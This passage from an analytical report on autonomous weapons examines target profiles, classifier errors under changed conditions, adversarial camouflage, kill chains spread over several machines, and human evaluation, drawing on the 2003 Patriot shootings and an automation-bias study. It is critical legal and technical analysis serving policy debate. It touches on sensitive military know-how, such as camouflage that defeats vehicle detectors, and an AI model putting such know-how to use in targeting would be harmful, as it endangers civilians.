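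### When nobody can state the profile

In his paper for Article 36, Moyes asks that commanders know what will fall within a weapon's profile, including the things nobody wants to hit. He does not expect them to know the exact sensor values that trigger the weapon. This is easy for the mine, because a commander who is told that it responds to "anything over 10 kilograms" can work out without an engineer's help that sheep and children could set it off.

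A trained classifier also has a definite profile in the mathematical sense, because every possible image scores either above or below the threshold. But that profile is a huge set of numerical weights that nobody can translate into a list of objects, so developers can only show the classifier examples and record what it matches. Moyes warns that the objects behind false matches may not resemble the target in any way a person would notice. Someone testing a tank profile would naturally try tractors and bulldozers, but if the classifier also matches a certain pattern of shadows on a warehouse roof, the tester may never find out.

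A test can also mislead if engineers choose the wrong examples. Moyes describes engineers who try a heat profile only on armoured vehicles and then tell the commander that the weapon targets only armoured vehicles. They would have measured how often the profile misses armoured vehicles, but not how often it matches other objects.

The ICRC regards using a weapon system as equivalent to firing blind if the user cannot understand, predict or explain its output. Commanders already rely on abilities they cannot explain, such as a trained soldier's ability to recognise a tank, which is a fair objection to the demand for explanation. The demand for prediction still stands, because people have long experience of soldiers' mistakes and can often guess what will confuse a soldier, whereas a classifier's mistakes may surprise even its developers.

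A strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026 may have involved a profile of this kind. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that investigators concluded Russian operators had sent a small drone towards the area and that the drone had then selected its own target, most likely propane tanks. The explosion killed three civilians. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the wreckage contained unencrypted object-recognition software with readable code. This account comes from Ukrainian officers and investigators, and outsiders cannot easily check it. Even a complete copy of the software might reveal only its category names and weights, so investigators would still have to run images through it to learn what it matched.

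If the operators did want to hit fuel tanks, the profile correctly matched the object they intended, but the attack still killed people at a civilian petrol station. Accurate recognition is therefore not enough to prevent such deaths.

### Tests under changed conditions

Because testing has to replace a stated profile, its value depends largely on whether the results hold in places and weather that the testers did not try. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the term "covariate shift" for a change in the distribution of the inputs. For instance, the trucks are the same, but the pictures are darker or have less contrast than those in training.

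*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested this with radar images. A standard modern neural network scored 99.1% at distinguishing ten types of vehicle in MSTAR, a public collection of military vehicle images that researchers have used for more than 25 years. Shaya then trained and tested the network on the same images with the central square blanked out, which removed the vehicle and left only a thin frame of ground. It still scored 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground around each type of vehicle evidently differed enough for the network to identify most of the vehicles without seeing them. Researchers had known about this weakness in MSTAR since the mid-2000s, so it was more important to find out what would happen on newer data.

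Shaya used a larger collection of radar images showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in several settings. Networks trained on images from sandstone and bare soil identified 96.8% of new images from those settings, but only 22.8% of images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. Training and testing with the background blanked out raised the result in the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors. Another model, which its developers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, did no better, with 16.8% on the full images.

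The most worrying result for a weapon is that the network usually mistook vehicle types it had not seen at the test angle for types it had. Shaya trained it on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but on images of another 10 types only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network correctly identified 9% of the test images of those 10 types and assigned 89.5% to one of the other 30. When no type had training images at the test angle, accuracy was 22.4%, so adding such images for some types made the network worse at identifying the rest. A weapon trained on good images of enemy trucks and poor images of local farm lorries could likewise label the lorries as enemy trucks.

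These experiments don't give an error rate for any real weapon. The study is a single-author preprint, though each figure is an average over three training runs. Naming one of 40 types is harder than separating tanks from cars, and the networks had to pick a type every time, whereas a weapon could have a threshold below which it does nothing. Shaya describes the errors as confident but reports only label counts, not measurements of confidence. Shaya proposes passing an image to a human analyst whenever the nearest reference image comes from a very different angle. If a weapon did this, a human would evaluate the doubtful cases, so the weapon would no longer meet Brehm's definition in those cases.

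A system that classifies clear pictures well can also do much worse in bad weather. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested several CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, using about 50 photographs of each of 18 types of military vehicle. They covered the test pictures with artificial snow, rain or bars, in steps from none of the image to all of it. Training the final layer of one model on a few military photographs raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%, but its robustness to snow fell from 54% to 36%. Robustness here means average accuracy over all levels of cover as a share of accuracy on clear pictures.

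Multiplying each pair of figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before the extra training and 32% after it. The training therefore improved accuracy greatly on clear pictures but hardly at all in snow. These averages include pictures that were almost or completely covered, which no person could have identified either, and the snow consisted of small grey dots. The researchers also ran each evaluation only once. Still, the 88% alone would give a buyer a poor idea of how the model performs in winter.

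An enemy can deliberately change the conditions. In 2026 Russian forces began painting trucks with bold stripes, apparently to confuse the recognition software on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint makes the trucks look unlike the training images, although a person can easily see through the disguise. He said developers could retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks, but the Russians could then change the pattern. Nobody quoted in the RFE/RL report says how often the stripes work. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation body, says that a human always authorizes the drone strikes.

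Laboratory evidence shows that changing an object's appearance can prevent a detector from recognising it. In a small test for *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, researchers altered the appearance of 18-centimetre model vehicles, and the detector missed every one. But results on models or on a screen may not carry over to a battlefield. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) cites earlier work in which physical patterns reduced detection, but explicitly does not claim that its own digital patterns would work on physical objects.

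Camouflage causes missed targets. The obvious responses are to lower the threshold or to train the classifier to recognise a wider range of vehicles, but both can bring civilian vehicles into the profile. De Cubber's example in the same report was a classifier trained on military buses, which should not start recognising school buses.

### Profiles that change after activation

So far the profile has stayed fixed while the world changed, but a weapon could also revise its profile during an attack, for example by adjusting to the vehicles its sensors detect. In the notation above, *P* would become *P*<sub>t</sub>, which depends on what the sensors have recorded since activation.

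Moyes objects in his paper for Article 36 that if a weapon changes its own profile during an attack, the commander's legal judgement concerns a profile that the weapon no longer uses. The commander considered what *P* would match in that area that morning, but by noon the weapon may be striking whatever matches a different profile. Moyes accepts people changing a profile between attacks, as long as they have approved the new profile and the commander understands it. The ICRC goes further and concludes that weapons whose learning changes how they apply force during an attack would likely be indiscriminate by nature, and so already illegal.

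Moyes also foresees a way around the legal review of new weapons. States have generally said that a significant change to a weapon requires a new review. But a government might argue that a new target profile does not alter the weapon, because its reviewers had already approved a weapon capable of changing its profile. Moyes thinks this would defeat the purpose of the review, because what counts as a target is one of the main things reviewers need to know.

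The best defence of changing profiles starts from the fact that fixed ones also fail. Shaya's networks stayed the same when the scene changed, and their accuracy collapsed. A weapon that adjusted to rain or a new background might make fewer false matches. Designers could also limit the adjustment so that the weapon can only remove readings from its original profile. *P*<sub>t</sub> would then always lie inside *P*, and a commander who had judged everything in *P* would have judged everything the weapon could match later. This would meet much of Moyes's objection, though the commander might still not know how many real targets the weapon would miss. The objection would still apply to profiles that can add readings. Moyes's suggested ban on any change during use would forbid both kinds.

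### Profiles of things not to strike

Some participants in the international debate have suggested giving weapons a second kind of profile, for things that should stop an attack. The standard example is a weapon that deactivates itself when it detects an ambulance. If *N* is the set of readings that indicate something protected, the rule becomes that the weapon may apply force when *s* ∈ *P*, *s* ∉ *N* and *C* holds.

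In his paper for Article 36, Moyes raises several objections to lists of protected profiles, despite their apparent benefit to civilians. Such a list in practice reverses the legal presumption of civilian status, because civilians would have to make themselves recognisable to the machine. The list would not protect an ambulance without visible markings, for example. If soldiers learned that a red cross stops certain weapons, they might misuse the emblem.

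Protected profiles also produce errors. An ambulance covered in mud might not match *N*, while a military truck might match it by accident. The commander would have to anticipate how two imperfect profiles interact. Moyes worries most that commanders who trust the safeguard may rely on the machine to make up for their own lack of information, and fire where they would otherwise have held back.

One can reply that if people use the weapon exactly as before, adding *N* can only prevent strikes, because every reading that now permits force also permitted it under the old rule. Moyes largely accepts this for a narrow case, a ship's missile defence that stops firing when radar shows an aircraft about to cross its line of fire. At sea only a few kinds of protected object are likely to appear, and radar can pick them out fairly well. He requires the crew to keep supervising the system as closely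 as before.

The benefit could disappear if commanders responded to the safeguard by using the weapon around more civilians. In the vehicle example, suppose a protected profile blocked half of the four expected civilian matches, leaving two. If the commander then felt free to use the weapon where there were 400 civilian vehicles instead of 200, the expected number would return to four. Moyes argues that users should assess the danger to civilians as if the safeguard did not work. Under that rule the ambulance profile would be worth having, although a military that paid for it may find the rule hard to follow.

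### Why legal status is hard to encode

An ambulance can be recognised by its appearance, but much of IHL depends on what people intend and what is happening around them. If two situations produce the same sensor reading but differ legally, no profile *P* can separate them, because the reading lies either inside *P* or outside it. A better algorithm would not help unless it also had more information.

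The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief is taking a direct part in hostilities if he means to help the enemy, but not if he wants to sell the weapons for personal gain, and a camera would record the same theft in either case. Similarly, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender can make nearly the same movements as one who is about to shoulder it.

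Even a clear signal may have no agreed meaning. France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. Even with an excellent white-flag detector, engineers would not know how the weapon should respond to a white flag.

In the 2019 note for Article 36 that contains the sensor-based definition, Brehm argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make the person holding it a valid target, even with added data on the person's clothing, gestures, height and location. She also asks what evidence could overturn the presumption that a person is a civilian. The law doesn't specify how much doubt a score of 0.87 leaves, but an engineer who sets the threshold for a weapon that uses such scores has to put a number on that doubt.

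An object's status can change while its appearance stays the same. A civilian lorry becomes a military objective while it carries troops to the front and stops being one afterwards. Engineers call this a "concept shift", which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* defines as a change in the correct labels while the inputs stay the same. Tanks and warships are much easier to classify because they are military by nature, and their status seldom depends on who is using them that day. The ICRC therefore distinguishes a weapon that responds to the signature of an enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger, from one aimed at utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, when fleeing families may be driving the same model.

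In her 2017 study for the Geneva Academy, Brehm draws on the legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti to distinguish rules from standards. A computer can apply a rule, such as the formula for a shell's trajectory. A standard such as proportionality does not fix the right answer in advance, so somebody has to interpret it in each case. For the opposite view, Brehm cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who wrote in 2007 that he was convinced robots could behave more ethically in war than human soldiers can.

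Arkin's argument has some force here, because soldiers also misjudge these situations, which the ICRC concedes are already complex for people. A soldier who sees only the thief's thermal image cannot tell what the thief intends any better than a classifier can. But the soldier may be able to wait, call out, or remember what a patrol reported an hour ago. Designers could give a machine some of that information too. Its profile would then have to cover combinations of images, reports and past events, and testers would have far more cases to check than with pictures of trucks.

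## How force is applied, and over what area and time

An autonomous weapon applies force only when an actuator responds to a match between a sensor reading and a target profile. An actuator is any part that turns a signal into a physical effect, such as the motor in a robot's arm. In a weapon, it may be a gun, a warhead or a fuze, the device that sets off an explosive charge.

In a simple landmine, the movement that compresses the spring also sets off the charge, so the match and the force are practically one event. Electronic weapons have more steps between the two. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report of an expert meeting, describes Trophy, which protects a tank from rocket-propelled grenades. Its radar detects the grenade, and a computer calculates whether it would hit the tank. If so, the system fires small metal balls at the grenade. An actuator can also launch a second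 weapon. The Mark 60 CAPTOR, a mine tethered to the seabed, releases a torpedo when it detects something that matches a stored submarine signature.

### What can still block a strike

The match rule includes a term, *C*, for everything besides the match that must be true before the weapon may apply force. *C* usually combines several requirements, and failing any one of them prevents the strike:

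*C* = armed, inside the boundary, within the time limit, and with ammunition left

A person often arms the weapon, as when a crew switches a gun to automatic fire. A boundary can be a line on a map or a depth of water. The MU90, a lightweight torpedo, does not operate above a certain depth, presumably to keep it away from ships on the surface. Boundaries can also move. The computer in C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, constantly receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to calculate "engagement zones" where the system may fire. C-RAM might therefore shoot at one mortar round and hold fire against an identical one five minutes later because an airliner is passing.

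According to a speaker at the same ICRC meeting, some sea mines have timers that shut them down after a maximum number of weeks, while others stay active for as long as the battery lasts. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain target-detecting submunitions from its ban, but only if they have both electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. Self-destruction blows the munition up, whereas self-deactivation leaves it inert once an essential part, such as the battery, has run out. The simplest limit is ammunition, since a munition with one warhead can strike only once.

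These safeguards can fail. A boundary based on satellite positioning is useless if an enemy feeds the weapon a false position, and the ICRC lists this deception, called spoofing, among the dangers of using AWS in war. The ICRC also says in its position paper that a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself fulfil a commander's duty to take precautions. Such a mechanism also does not take a weapon outside Brehm's definition, because a timer can stop a strike without anyone looking at the sensor data.

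### Kinetic and other force

Brehm's definition in Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) covers actuators that apply "kinetic or other force". Kinetic force comes from moving matter, such as bullets or fragments. Brehm does not list the other kinds, but she quotes a Swiss statement that autonomous weapon systems should include weapons with effects short of death, including injury, the destruction of objects and "non-kinetic effects such as through cyber operations". A laser that burns through a drone's casing clearly applies "other force".

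The definition would be far too broad if every automatic electronic effect counted as force. Its reference to a human decision to attack provides the best limit, because IHL defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. This limit is difficult to apply to jammers, laser dazzlers and cyber operations.

Suppose a jammer detects the radio link of an enemy drone and automatically transmits noise on the same frequency. It has a sensor and a profile, and its transmitter is the actuator. If the drone only loses its video for a minute, the effect is hard to describe as violence. If the jammer's users expect the drone to crash onto a road, they expect physical damage, and the case for counting the jammer as an AWS is much stronger. The ICRC's 2016 working definition would probably include more jammers, because it lists "neutralize" alongside "damage" and "destroy" as ways of attacking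 a target.

A dazzler shines a laser that temporarily overwhelms an eye or a camera. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers bans weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so it does not settle the status of a device with temporary effects. An automatic dazzler that targets a drone's camera works much like the jammer. One that targets a driver's eyes acts directly on a human body and may cause a crash, so it fits "other force" better. Someone who thinks force requires lasting injury could disagree. Brehm would probably not exclude the dazzler for being less than lethal, since she criticises a German army paper of October 2019 for leaving out less-than-lethal weapons.

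In a cyber operation, malicious code might search a network for a certain type of pump controller and then run the pump until it breaks. The damage is physical, though the actuator is the enemy's own pump. The sensor is harder to identify, because Brehm writes of sensors that acquire data "in the world" and the code only reads data on a network. The Swiss statement supports a broad reading. Code that only copies files would fall outside the definition, but lawyers disagree about code that disables a radar for an hour without damaging it. Brehm's wording does not settle this, so a treaty that used it would have to specify whether a temporary loss of function counts as force.

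### A chain spread over several machines

The sensor, the algorithm and the actuator can be far apart. Suppose an unarmed drone films a road and sends the pictures to a computer 40 kilometres away. The computer compares each vehicle with the profile of a military truck. When it finds a match, it checks that the truck is inside the permitted area and that the time limit has not passed. It then sends coordinates and a firing command to an unmanned vehicle carrying missiles, which fires without anyone having looked at the pictures.

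Examined one at a time, none of these machines appears to be an AWS. The drone has no weapon, and the computer has neither a weapon nor a sensor. The missile vehicle fires at the coordinates it receives, much as an artillery crew does, so on its own it seems to apply force to a "where and when". But those coordinates come from the computer's analysis of the drone's pictures and no person chose them, so the machines together apply force to a "what". A definition limited to single platforms would miss this system, and an army could evade the definition by moving the computer out of the missile vehicle.

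Missile defences already work similarly. Ajey Lele, a retired Indian air force officer, told the ICRC meeting that ground radars detect short-range threats and satellites detect distant ones. A control unit then calculates the threat's path and signals the most suitable unit to intercept it. Brian Hall of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff called C-RAM a system of systems for the same reason. One participant at the meeting wanted to judge autonomy by the whole system rather than its parts. It takes the drone, computer and missile vehicle together to form a weapon that finds its own targets.

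Militaries call the sequence from finding a target to striking it a kill chain. According to *Autonomy in weapons systems*, at the 2019 Dubai Airshow General David Goldfein, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, presented a simulated attack on an enemy ship in which the kill chain was almost fully automated. Such a chain would fall outside Brehm's definition if an officer studied the sensor data about the ship before the strike, but not if the only people involved were technicians keeping the data links running.

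Spreading the chain out also means that a communications failure can prevent a strike. If the drone loses its link to the computer, the missile vehicle receives no coordinates and cannot fire. A weapon that carries all its parts can keep striking after its link fails, and its users may then be unable to stop it.

The boundary of a dispersed system can be hard to define. A sensible way to define it is to trace back from the strike through the data that determined its time and place. This would include the drone and the classifying computer, but leave out a weather satellite whose forecast only helped the commander choose the day.

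### Area, duration, strikes and force

A weapon that meets the definition operates over an area and a period in which no person chooses its individual strikes. This area and period may differ from the distance and time the weapon travels. The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, an American weapon still in development in 2016, flies to a location and only then uses its sensors to determine a target. An enemy can judge from the missile's range how far away the danger may start, but the commander needs to know the area it searches once it arrives, because that area limits which ships it might hit.

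How far a weapon moves and how long it operates can vary separately. A seabed mine may stay in one place for weeks while ships come to it, whereas a loitering munition, which circles while it looks for targets, may cover a large area in an hour. The 2016 ICRC report gives figures for two loitering munitions, both of which relied on a human operator at the time to select and attack targets. The Hero 30 had a range of 40 kilometres and could fly for 30 minutes, while TARES had a range of 200 kilometres and could fly for four hours. If each could search anywhere within its range, TARES would have 25 times the area and eight times the flying time. If target selection were automated in both, a commander using TARES would therefore have to foresee what it might encounter over a much larger area and a longer time.

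In a policy note on regulation for Article 36 (2019), Moyes describes a "window of uncertainty" about the effects of force when no commander has set its time and place. A larger area contains more places the commander knows little about, and a longer mission leaves more time for the situation to change. A delay before the weapon starts searching also adds uncertainty, since a careful judgement made at dawn may be wrong by noon even if the search lasts only a minute. The ICRC requires users to assess in advance every possible strike across the whole area and period, including changes they can reasonably foresee. Users may be able to do this for a few minutes over open sea, but it is hard to imagine anyone doing it for a week over a city.

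The number of strikes depends on the ammunition, any limit the user sets, and how many times sensor data match the target profile. With more strikes, the same weakness in the profile can cause harm more times. A speaker at the 2016 meeting said that 13 engagements by Patriot, an American air-defence system, had apparently included two attacks on friendly forces. That is about 15%, but the sample is far too small to predict the rate in future engagements.

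The force of each strike determines how much harm it can do. TARES carried a 20-kilogram warhead, and the Hero 30 carried a half-kilogram one. In his *Target profiles* paper for Article 36, Moyes contrasts a warhead that spreads blast and fragments over a wide area with a bullet or a single explosively formed projectile. The wide-area warhead endangers people near the target who never matched the profile, and its user cannot check who they are without knowing where the strike will happen. The UK argued in March 2019 that emerging technology could allow smaller and more precise weapons in cities. Moyes accepts that this may be true, but notes that states have set no clear limit on the explosive force a sensor-targeted weapon may use there.

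### How exposure grows with time

The earlier vehicle example had 10 military and 200 civilian vehicles, with expected matches of 9.5 and 4. Suppose instead that 200 civilian vehicles enter the area every hour for three hours, while the same 10 military vehicles stay there. Expected civilian matches rise to 200 × 3 × 0.02 = 12. Expected military matches stay at 9.5, so civilian vehicles make up 12 of 21.5 expected matches, or about 56%.

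If a mission lasts *T* hours and civilian vehicles arrive at a rate of *a* per hour, the civilian share is *aTq* / (*N*<sub>m</sub>*p* + *aTq*), where *N*<sub>m</sub>, *p* and *q* are defined as before. These figures are again illustrative.

| Mission | Military matches | Civilian matches | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 9.5 | 2 | 17% |
| 1 hour | 9.5 | 4 | 30% |
| 3 hours | 9.5 | 12 | 56% |
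| 12 hours | 9.5 | 48 | 83% |

The calculation assumes that the sensors scan each vehicle once, that traffic is steady, that match rates stay constant, and that even the shortest mission is long enough to scan all 10 military vehicles. Repeated scans could make the result much worse. If a civilian vehicle had an independent 2% chance of matching at each scan, ten scans would give it an 18% chance of matching at least once. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a lorry that wrongly matches once will probably match again.

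The table counts matches, but a weapon can strike every match only if it has enough ammunition. If the vehicles again pass in random order, a single munition would hit about 0.3 civilian vehicles on average in the first hour, and two more hours would barely change that figure because the munition would almost certainly have exploded already. A weapon that struck every match for three hours would hit 12 civilian vehicles.

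Using a single munition protects civilians much less if the commander's information is out of date. Suppose the military vehicles leave just before the search begins, while 200 civilian vehicles still pass during the hour. If the munition's target profile correctly rejects 98% of civilian vehicles and matches are independent, the chance that at least one vehicle matches is 1 − 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or about 98%. The munition would then almost certainly hit a civilian vehicle.

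A commander can also reduce the number of civilian vehicles that enter. If fences and guards cut that number to five an hour, the expected number of civilian matches over three hours falls to 0.3. The CCW already requires armies to mark, monitor and fence the areas where they lay certain landmines. Moyes warns in his *Target profiles* paper for Article 36 that fences decay, that guards may have to flee, and that this approach can shift the burden of staying away onto civilians.

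### Why a ten-second engagement still qualifies

In the policy note for Article 36, Moyes treats area, duration and the number of strikes as things to control within the broad category of sensor-targeted weapons, not as criteria for which weapons belong to it. Suppose a crew switches a ship's gun to automatic for ten seconds, during which its radar detects a missile and the gun fires. If nobody evaluates the radar data first, the crew and gun meet Brehm's definition, just as they would if the gun stayed on automatic all night. The shorter period makes the gun easier to control because the crew can check the surrounding sea and sky beforehand and expect little to change.

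Tight limits have probably helped existing systems avoid accidents. A speaker told the 2016 ICRC meeting that nobody had reported collateral damage from C-RAM in 11 years, and that the system operated for limited periods. Sari (2026) expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and environments, so past limits may not continue.

Area and time would affect the classification if a commander limited force to a single point and a single instant. Sensor data then could not determine where or when force was applied, so Brehm's definition would exclude the weapon, as it excludes a shell whose sensor only sets off the charge at the end of a trajectory that a person chose. Ten seconds is well short of that extreme when a missile could arrive from any direction, because the radar data still determine when the gun fires and where it points.

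## What counts as human evaluation of sensor data

Under this definition, a ship's gun set to fire automatically for ten seconds is an autonomous weapon if nobody evaluates the radar data before it fires. In practice a sailor is usually at the radar screen, so the classification depends on what that sailor does. Brehm's note for Article 36 does not explain the phrase "human evaluation of the sensor data prior to force application". She does not say how long the evaluation must take, how much the person must know, or whether the person must be able to stop the weapon.

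The definition's wording settles a few points and leaves readers to infer the rest. A human must do the evaluating, so a second algorithm that checks the first is not enough. The human must evaluate "the sensor data", which in context means the data that the algorithms classify, so a commander who studied a satellite photograph the day before has not met the requirement. The evaluation must also happen before the weapon applies force.

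### What the person has to see

An operator's display might show the camera picture itself, or it might show a track, which is a moving mark with a calculated speed, height and direction. The simplest display shows only the machine's classification, such as the words "enemy truck" beside a button.

A useful test of human evaluation is whether the display gives a person enough information to disagree with the machine. A picture of a lorry usually does, and a track sometimes does, because an operator may doubt the label "missile" on an object descending along the route to a friendly airfield. A label alone does not, because it shows only the machine's conclusion. This test is more useful than insisting on strictly raw data, which would be unreasonable because few operators could read a radar's raw stream of numbers, and even a thermal picture is a computer's rendering in colours that an engineer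 chose.

The earlier vehicle example shows how much this matters. The weapon's profile produced 9.5 expected matches with military vehicles and 4 with civilian ones. The table adds an operator who must approve each match, and it assumes the weapon strikes everything the operator approves. The figures are again invented.

| What the operator does | Military vehicles struck | Civilian vehicles struck | Civilian share |
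|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only a label and approves every match | 9.5 | 4 | 30% |
| Sees only a label and refuses half at random | 4.75 | 2 | 30% |
| Studies every picture | 8.55 | 1 | 10% |
| Studies one picture in four and approves the rest | 9.3 | 3.25 | 26% |

In this example, an operator who studies a picture recognises three-quarters of the civilian vehicles and wrongly rejects a tenth of the military ones. An operator who sees only a label can reduce the number of strikes by being more cautious, but cannot reduce the proportion that hit civilian vehicles.

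Operators may also know things that the sensors did not record. Someone who has heard over the radio that a school bus is on the road can reject a label without seeing an image. This is a safeguard, but under the 2019 wording it does not count as evaluating the sensor data.

### When the person looks, and with what power

A human evaluation can count even if it happens some time before the strike, provided it concerns the target that the weapon eventually hits. With some missiles, for example, the operator first selects a particular radar signal. If such a missile loses its target and finds another that fits its profile, nobody has evaluated the data on the new target. The ICRC's definition similarly excludes weapons whose only relevant autonomy is "locking on" to a target that people have already defined.

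The definition sets no minimum time for evaluation, and one would be hard to choose, because twenty seconds may be plenty to recognise a tank in an empty desert but far too little to judge what a man in a crowd is doing. The definition also does not require training. A person who cannot tell a tank from a tractor in a thermal image evaluates the image badly, but that is still evaluation in the ordinary sense of the word.

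Whether the evaluator must be able to refuse the use of force is a harder question. Taken literally, the definition would not count a weapon as autonomous if a person studied its sensor images before it fired, even if nobody could stop it from firing. Brehm can hardly have meant that. Her sentence describes how equipment carries out the human decision to attack, and an evaluation that cannot affect whether force is used plays no part in carrying out that decision. The evaluation should therefore count only if the use of force depends on it. Brehm does not state this condition, so a treaty that borrowed her words would have to add it.

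### Approval, veto and monitoring

The following classifications apply the 2019 wording to four ways of placing a person beside the same weapon.

| Arrangement | The person's role | Is it an AWS? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval after viewing the data | Studies the picture, then fires or refuses | No |
| Approval of a label alone | Sees the machine's conclusion and presses a button | Probably, unless a person also fixed the time and place |
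| Veto within a countdown | Can cancel before the weapon fires by itself | Yes if nobody studies the data; disputed if somebody does |
| Monitoring without practical power | Watches but cannot act in time | Yes |

The definition excludes weapons whose operator approves an attack after viewing the sensor data, even if the operator makes a mistake. A hasty look at the data still counts as an evaluation because the definition sets no standard for quality.

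Brehm's definition differs from its main rivals when an operator approves a label without seeing the data behind it. The Pentagon and the ICRC define autonomous weapons by the lack of human intervention after activation, so a weapon that needs a button press for each shot falls outside their definitions. Under Brehm's definition, that operator has not evaluated the sensor data. But her definition also requires that people have not fixed the specific times and places where force is used. An officer who receives coordinates, checks them on a map and chooses the hour of the strike has fixed the time and place, so the weapon is not an AWS. If an operator instead presses a flashing button within two seconds, without knowing where the missile will go, they have not fixed either in any useful sense, and the crew and weapon together are better classed as an AWS. Many governments would object to that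 classification because a human must act before every shot.

With a veto, the weapon fires unless somebody stops it. Suppose it waits ten seconds after each match and fires 12 times in a night without anyone pressing "cancel". The log would look the same whether the operator studied all 12 pictures and agreed with each match, was on the telephone, or was asleep. An unused veto therefore does not show that anyone evaluated the sensor data. It does not even show that the operator was awake, which pressing an approval button would.

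If the operator studied a picture and deliberately let the countdown run, a person evaluated the data before the system applied force. Judging each engagement separately would exclude that one from the definition but include the next, when a telephone call kept the operator from evaluating the data. Brehm's word "configurations" suggests a more consistent reading, in which the definition covers the arrangement as a whole. This arrangement applies force whether or not anybody evaluates the data, so it is an AWS in both engagements. The ICRC reaches the same result more directly, because it counts supervised defensive guns as AWS even though their users can cancel or suspend an attack.

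An operator's veto can turn into mere monitoring even when the equipment stays the same. Ten seconds may be enough to judge one incoming object, but if 30 arrive together, the operator has a third of a second for each and the cancel button is of little use. The same happens when one person supervises too many weapons or the communications link fails.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the war in Iraq, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing the pilot and navigator. The battery's crew decided to fire. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, describes the information they had. Their radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading directly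 towards them. The battery sent an electronic query for a friendly identification code and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide.

The battery crew could not tell from the symbol why it was wrong. Engineers had based the computer's criteria on anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them so broad that a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

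The crew followed their rules of engagement, so it would be unfair to call this simple carelessness. The Ministry of Defence reports that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training did not focus on recognising false alarms. MIT Technology Review describes the Patriot display as a screen of icons that represent the computers' conclusions. A crew with this training, this display and a minute to act will usually accept those conclusions.

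Patriot also classified another coalition aircraft as a ballistic missile and fired on it, killing one more airman. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed both shootings. It found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. Such a design suits a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Even if the software had handled 99.99% of those sorties correctly, the rest would have produced about four false missile symbols alongside the nine real ones, and an operator who trusted every symbol would have been wrong almost a third of the time.

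The Defense Science Board also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, and warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the shootings. So the evidence does not show that deference to the computer was the only cause of the airmen's deaths. The Board did recommend giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to make this possible.

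The Tornado case is hard to classify under Brehm's definition. The crew had a symbol, a direction of travel and a missing reply, which is more than a bare label, and some people would call their use of this information an evaluation. But they saw nothing that looked like an aeroplane, so on a strict reading they only approved the machine's conclusion.

### An experiment on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an adversary's, a task much like the Patriot crew's.

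Participants began with five practice pictures and learned after each whether they had been right. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, little better than guessing. Then, in each of ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. After they answered, most received a recommendation from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and determined at random whether its recommendation was correct. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

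Participants changed their first answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. That figure probably understates the adviser's influence, because random advice would agree with a participant's first answer about half the time. If participants changed their answers only when the adviser disagreed, they did so in roughly 46% of the disagreements, even though the adviser was right only about half the time.

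When the advice came from an algorithm, participants with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Harder pictures increased switching by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the algorithm as extensively tested increased it by about 1.7 points. These effects are modest. Participants were also slightly more willing to follow a well-tested human analyst than a well-tested algorithm, so people defer to confident human advisers as well as to machines.

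Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people switched answers. Some switches corrected a mistake, so this doesn't show how often people trusted the machine too much. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. They also committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas a Patriot crew sees the symbol first. A crew might therefore defer more than these participants did, although good training could reduce that deference.

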